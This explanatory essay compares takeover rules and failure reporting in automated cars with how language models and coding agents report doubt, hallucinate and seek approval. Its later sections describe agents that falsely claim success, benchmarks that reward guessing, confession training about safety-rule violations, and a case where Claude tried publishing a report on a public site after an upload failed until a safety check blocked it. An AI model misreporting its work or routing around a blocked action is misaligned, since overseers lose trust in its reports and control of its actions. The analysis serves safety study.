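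| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or both; switch off films and other distractions on its screens; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the signal more insistent and include a vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If it can change lanes by itself, it should look for the safest available place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. The driver can still take over while the car slows down.

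The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It also looks for signs of availability such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds it must issue a demand. When the driver takes the wheel in response to a demand, the system may switch off only if it also detects that the driver is paying attention to the driving, for instance by looking mainly at the road. These checks are sensible, but a driver can pass them without understanding the situation.

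Ten seconds to take over is within the range that researchers recommend, though it won't be enough for every driver. The automatic stop makes this less serious, because the car stops if the driver does nothing. A driver who grabs the wheel in the ninth second and steers the wrong way may be in more danger, because taking over cancels the stop.

The 10-second rule also requires a car that can keep driving safely for that long. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 or so to stop within the normal braking limit. The regulation requires its sensors to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead at that speed, which the car covers in just over 4 seconds. If a stationary lorry comes into view at 150 metres, the driver has no realistic chance of taking over in time, so the regulation requires the system to brake hard or swerve by itself.

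This timetable starts only when the system detects that it needs to hand over control. The regulation requires the system to "recognise all situations in which it needs to transition the control", but a learned system that can't tell it is wrong won't start the 10-second period.

On 24 June 2026, UNECE adopted Regulation 185, a broader regulation for automated driving that includes fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), said that the draft relies more on a safety case (the manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must keep monitoring how their vehicles perform and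 report on it. This monitoring needs to cover crashes and near misses as well as takeover requests, or it will miss silent failures. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the old one.

### Experiments on silent failures

Most takeover experiments begin with a request that the driver take control. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews the smaller number that begin without a request. In one study, a lane-keeping system failed without warning, and drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

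Wang and colleagues tested whether a display that lays graphics over the road could help. They showed a simulated view from a Level 2 car to 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who knew driver assistance systems, in four groups of 12. The first group saw no graphics. The second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, the third saw a green line for the path the car planned over the next 3 to 5 seconds, and the fourth saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

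Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car issued no takeover request. The graphics showed the failure only indirectly, with no box around a pedestrian or with the green line running straight through them. To benefit from the graphics, the driver had to compare them with the road and notice the mismatch.

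After each event, the drivers rated their trust in the car and their situation awareness, meaning how well they felt they had understood what was happening. The table gives the significant differences from the group without graphics, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Display | Situation awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.61 (0.17 to 1.04) | No significant difference |
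| Planned path | No significant difference | +15.5 (2.4 to 28.7) |
| Both | No significant difference | +20.8 (8.0 to 33.5) |

The boxes raised awareness by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the combined display raised trust by about three-quarters. Awareness was 0.45 points lower with the combined display than with the boxes alone, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display contained too much visual information. They treat higher trust as a benefit, but this car failed silently six times in one drive, so a display that raises trust without clearly raising awareness could make the driver less careful.

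Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the events analysed, and the displays had no significant direct effect on this rate (p = 0.2). In a path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, all three displays were linked to greater awareness, which was in turn linked to more successful takeovers. The indirect effects, on the model's own scale, were 0.43 for the boxes, 0.33 for the path and 0.21 for both together. Only the boxes had a clear indirect effect on how early drivers took over.

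This indirect evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned the displays at random, but they couldn't do the same with awareness. Drivers also rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended, and someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well rate it highly for that reason. With 12 people per display, the study could also easily have missed a moderate direct effect.

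Light and visibility mattered much more. The odds of taking over in time were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about 9 times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. Awareness was slightly lower at night, although the study's discussion section describes it as higher. The drivers had practised with one silent failure and then faced six more, whereas on a real road months might pass without one, and drivers might stop comparing the graphics with the road.

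### Displays of uncertainty

A car can also show a continuous estimate of how well it can drive itself. In a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, 59 Swedish drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through snow, and one group saw a display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to continue. On average, that group took control faster when necessary and trusted the car less. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they relied on the display to judge when to look up.

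In 2019, Kunze and colleagues tested a different design, an animated heartbeat with a number beside it, while drivers worked on a visual search task. Drivers adjusted how often they looked up according to the level of uncertainty, and their takeovers were safer. But the display significantly increased their workload and made them worse at the search task. These drawbacks recur on every trip, including the great majority on which nothing goes wrong.

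Feng cites evidence that drivers can rate takeover information more highly even when objective measures of their situation awareness do not improve, so helping people feel better informed may not be enough.

An uncertainty display and a display of detected objects also fail in different ways. If the car misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow with high confidence, the heartbeat display stays calm. Boxes around detected objects can still reveal the error, because a driver watching the road sees the pedestrian and notices that the box is missing. The boxes therefore suit Level 2, where drivers have to watch the road anyway. At Level 3, a driver who is reading wouldn't notice the missing box.

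### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes the two jobs it leaves to people, monitoring and taking over, harder. Even a highly motivated person can watch closely for only about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy when taking over. Operators also build a mental picture of what the process is doing by controlling it, and someone who has only been watching has to assemble that picture under pressure. Since a takeover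 usually means something unusual has happened, the person then needs more skill than normal operation required.

She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault. If a valve begins to leak, the controller may compensate until it reaches its limit, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already far from normal. Similarly, a car that steers against a slowly deflating tyre could hide the fault from its driver until it can no longer compensate. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

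The takeover experiments support part of this argument, showing that distracted drivers respond more slowly and that drivers have poor control in the first seconds after taking over. But most of the experiments last an hour or so, so they can't show how skills fade over years. Pilots are required to rehearse emergencies in simulators to counter that loss, while ordinary drivers are not. Bainbridge also noted that simulator training can't cover faults nobody has foreseen.

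### When the system can stop by itself

One reply to Bainbridge is that the machine should be able to reach a safe state without a person's help, so that a slow or confused operator matters much less. The minimum risk manoeuvre partly follows this approach. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, describes a similar arrangement in a global technical regulation on automated driving. Some driving features require a "fallback user" who can resume control, and the car must check that this person is ready. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Other features must work without a fallback user.

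On many roads, a car that stops on a hard shoulder with its lights flashing is probably safer than one that a half-awake driver has just taken over. But the car needs enough working sensors, brakes and steering to get there, and the fault may have disabled some of them. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing or in front of a fire station creates a new danger. The ability to stop also doesn't help with a silent failure.

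An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop, so when the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, someone had to keep flying. Some small aircraft can now reach a safe stop by landing themselves if the pilot is incapacitated, but that takes many minutes of flying with reliable data. A system that has lost its airspeed readings may be unable to do it. Bainbridge's argument therefore still largely applies to aircraft, and designers still have to plan for a person who takes over in poor conditions.

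### Remote helpers and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. When a situation is unclear, a car can send a question to remote staff, who answer or suggest a route while the car continues to do the driving. Each staff member can serve many cars because most cars need no help most of the time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Reuters and other news organizations reported that Waymo cars had stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

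Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

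Even a well-staffed service can fail this way. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars that together send 200 requests an hour at random times, and each request takes a helper one minute on average. That is enough work for 3.3 helpers. If eight are on duty, standard queueing formulas predict that about 2% of requests have to wait, and that those wait about 13 seconds on average.

Now suppose a power cut leads 240 of the cars to request confirmation at almost the same moment. Eight helpers can answer eight requests a minute, so the last of these cars waits 30 minutes. Because ordinary requests keep arriving, the backlog takes about 51 minutes to clear. It would take longer if the cars went on to the next dark junction and sent new requests. To answer all 240 within two minutes, the company would need 120 helpers, although on a normal day there is work for three or four.

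The average fails as a guide because the requests are no longer independent. If each of N cars has a probability p of asking for help in a given period, and every pair of cars has a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of requests is:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

In this example, the company expects about 17 requests in five minutes, and eight helpers can answer 40. If the cars' requests are independent, the standard deviation is about 4, so more than 40 requests are extremely unlikely. With a correlation of only 0.01 between cars, the standard deviation rises to about 13. The limit of 40 is then less than two standard deviations above the average, and demand will occasionally exceed it. The average is 17 in both cases, so a company that looks only at its average workload would miss the difference.

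Adding staff is an expensive way to handle a rare event. The company could also group identical requests, so that one helper confirms a rule for every car in the blacked-out area, or let the cars handle more junctions with failed traffic lights without asking, as Waymo proposed. Both would shorten the queue, but a person would check fewer cars' decisions separately. If the helper's answer is wrong for a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, every car that arrives there may make the same mistake.

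## How language models and agents report doubt and failure

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can express doubt in ordinary words, such as "I think it was 1912, but I'm not certain", whereas a driverless taxi that needs help sends a fixed type of request. The hedge identifies the doubtful claim in terms that any reader understands, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the chance of an error, because the model generates it in the same way as the claim, by predicting what text should come next.

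### Four ways to estimate confidence

The confidence estimate that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model already calculates. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, their product is 36%. Long answers would nearly always score low on this measure, so developers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives the equivalent of 71% per token.

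*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested this average on six small models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. A randomly chosen wrong answer scored lower than a randomly chosen right one between 72.5% and 85.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the Qwen3 models, the score worked worst on the largest. Calculating the score takes almost no extra computation, but some providers don't give users the probabilities it requires. The score also mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them. A common misconception can also score high, because it can be very probable text.

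A user can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or look for hedges in its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the reply can depend on how the user asks. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the type of coal that is brown and fibrous, but replied that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it replied that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when the question began with those words.

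The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Different wordings can have the same meaning, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before they measure the disagreement. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then:

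semantic entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. The table compares two invented questions, each asked ten times.

| | What is the capital of France? | When did the museum open? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | "Paris" (5), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (2) | "1912" (6), "1921" (3), "1902" (1) |
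| Entropy of the wordings | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the meanings | 0 | 0.90 |

For the museum, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90. A monitor that compared only the wordings would rate the question about France as the more doubtful of the two, and grouping the answers by meaning corrects this.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each question, the method has to generate about ten extra answers and compare their meanings. It can also raise false alarms by grouping answers wrongly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers.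 More seriously, a model trained on a common mistake may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of zero even though the answer is wrong.

The last method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network while it answers. Developers train the probe on answers that people have labelled right or wrong. Running it takes little computation, but it requires access to the network's internals, and the labels cost money. In the same tests, a probe ranked answers correctly 69% of the time, and it did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, take such failures as evidence that the network's internal state often lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, a better probe wouldn't help in those cases.

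### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Then, in post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether language models could judge their own answers. In their P(True) method, the model receives a question, several possible answers and the answer to be judged, and researchers record the probability it assigns to the word "True". Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) ranked answers correctly 70% of the time and seemed to improve with model size.

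OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, but that post-training made the match worse. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blames post-training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

Fixing calibration would solve only part of the problem, because a model can have the right average confidence without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time (a ranking score of 71%). To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or about 390 of 750 on a set of 1,000 questions. At a ranking score of 85%, the top of the range they found in most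 published results, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the score reaches 95%.

Newer models that reason at length before answering are not clearly better at reporting doubt. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning led models to make more false statements and abstain less often, and others in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better.

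### Why tests may reward guessing

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday. The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

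Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a 20% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it guesses on all 40, it should get 8 right and 32 wrong, which would raise its score from 60 to 68.

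| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it answers "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 60 |
| 1 point | 36 | 60 |
| 3 points | −28 | 60 |

For a single question with probability p of a right answer and a penalty of k points for a wrong one:

expected score from answering = p − k × (1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than k / (k + 1). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough to justify answering. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 75% with a penalty of 3 points. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 points, or an 80% threshold, to grade assistants that answer questions from a collection of documents. The same rule applies to alerts, with declining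 a question the model would have got right as the false alarm and answering wrongly as the miss.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know". A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the effect of this grading with two OpenAI models' published scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

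In a test of one simple remedy, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered a question twice, compared the two answers, and declined if they disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who judged the remedy by accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question so that a model can adjust to the stakes. With the rule stated, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini in accuracy, presumably because it then guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty.

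The mathematics of the incentive to guess is hard to dispute, but how much that incentive contributes to made-up answers is not settled. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a model may make up an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded guessing, and that the 2025 analysis names both causes without separating them by experiment. Vempala himself calls the 2025 work "entirely theoretical".

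Tests are only one source of pressure on models to answer confidently. People who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and models learn from those ratings. Changing how public tests are scored wouldn't change those preferences. Some tests, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, already give credit for declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that several training methods now reward abstention, though researchers still evaluate the resulting models with right-or-wrong grading.

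OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. That is true, but the simulation by Yona and colleagues shows how many correct answers a model may also withhold if it abstains to avoid hallucinating. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses the theory of computation to reach a similar conclusion, that for some classes of question, a system that never gives a wrong answer may have to sharply restrict which questions it answers.

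### Hedges and their readers

Yona and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the model gives the doubtful answer but hedges it to match its internal uncertainty. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Readers would get the correct answers that a model withholds when it abstains, but the hedging would not warn them of an error that the model repeats every time.

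Current hedges are far from this standard. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete form and a form that left out who or what it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became a question about "this chief".

The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

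If we treat a hedge as an alert for a wrong answer, its hit rate was 24.7% and its false-alarm rate was 11.1%. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time. Ranking answers by how doubtful their wording was placed a wrong answer above a right one only 56% of the time. The models also did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often when information was missing, which is when a reader would most need a hedge.

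These figures probably understate what the models can do. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedging, and used the lowest reasoning settings or turned reasoning off. The two raters often disagreed about what counted as a hedge until they reread their definitions and scored the answers again.

Such wording is of limited help to people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, compared the confidence of three language models with the confidence that people placed in their answers. It calls the difference in accuracy between the two the calibration gap. People's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did, a difference the paper calls the discrimination gap.

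The researchers then worded each explanation to match the model's confidence in that answer. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's estimates generally remained less accurate than the models'. The models' confidence scores therefore contained useful information that their usual explanations had left out, and readers used it once the wording conveyed it. A developer can make this change without improving the model's ability to detect its errors.

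### Errors over many steps

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. It may take hundreds of steps on one task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If every step has to be right and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for each step:

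| Steps | 98% right per step | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 37% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without failing. If its confidence at each step is also 99%, a monitor that alerts when confidence falls below 95% would never raise an alert. Small calibration errors also compound. If the agent is 99% confident at each step but right only 98% of the time, its chance of success over 100 steps falls to about 13%.

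Real agents can do better than this, because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent corrects nine out of ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. This works for mistakes with visible effects, such as a bug that crashes a program.

Other mistakes make every later step look correct. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old customer records, and at the third step it opens the live database instead of a copy. It then finds the right table, selects the right dates and deletes the matching rows, but in the wrong database. The agent may be justified in having high confidence in each of these steps, given the previous one, even though the task has already gone wrong. A confidence estimate for the whole task would have to cover the agent's reading of the request and its early assumptions. Repeating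 the whole task ten times and comparing the results, as is done to measure semantic entropy, would be slow and expensive, and some actions can't be repeated.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

An agent usually writes a short report at the end of a task. Suppose it was asked to repair a program and reports that the program now works, although the tests still fail after several attempts. This false report is worse than a silent failure because it gives the user a reason not to check. If an agent completes 37 of 100 long tasks, and reports success on those 37 and on 40 of the 63 it fails, only 48% of its success reports are true.

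Benchmarks that reward guessing may encourage agents to claim success when they have failed. SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, gives credit only if the agent's changes pass a set of tests. An agent that reports it couldn't repair the program gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair and claims success.

Yona and colleagues describe work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to "confess". The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations. A likely reason is that an agent that skipped a test can find that fact in the record of its actions, while an agent with a false belief has no record showing that the belief is false. Confession training might therefore help an agent admit that it skipped work, but help much less when it did the work wrongly.

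A check outside the agent is safer for both. Ordinary software can compare the agent's report with the command log to check whether the tests ran and passed. This catches false claims about the tests, but not faults that the tests don't cover.

Agents may also fail to report a setback because they find a way around it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate safety check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. For the user, the right time for an alert was when the upload failed, before Claude chose a substitute.

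### When agents ask for clarification

An agent can avoid some failures by asking before it acts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the programming agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

From a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic listed the most common reasons for stopping:

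| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason closely resembles the missing information in Sadi and colleagues' experiment. Claude's questions increased with complexity, which suggests that they have some connection with real doubt, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the reasons itself, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented the company from inspecting the underlying conversations. Researchers would need tasks with known gaps in information to find out how many necessary questions an agent fails to ask.

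Users change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from checking each action to watching for trouble. That can work well while they are watching, but Bainbridge pointed out that people are poor at sustained monitoring.

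### Approval prompts and alarm fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a form of alarm fatigue, since nearly every prompt concerns a harmless command.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who examined every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

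In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the cry-wolf effect, though tiredness could also have contributed.

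Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The company's totals give these counts:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' judgement would have caught only six more, because the testers refused just 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some dangerous commands may have been harder for both to recognize.

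The comparison favours a product that Anthropic sells. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people may take more care with their own projects. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones.

On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, when a classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking for approval each time. Users should see far fewer prompts in auto mode, and a larger share of them should concern a real risk. Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether people examine these rarer prompts more carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.
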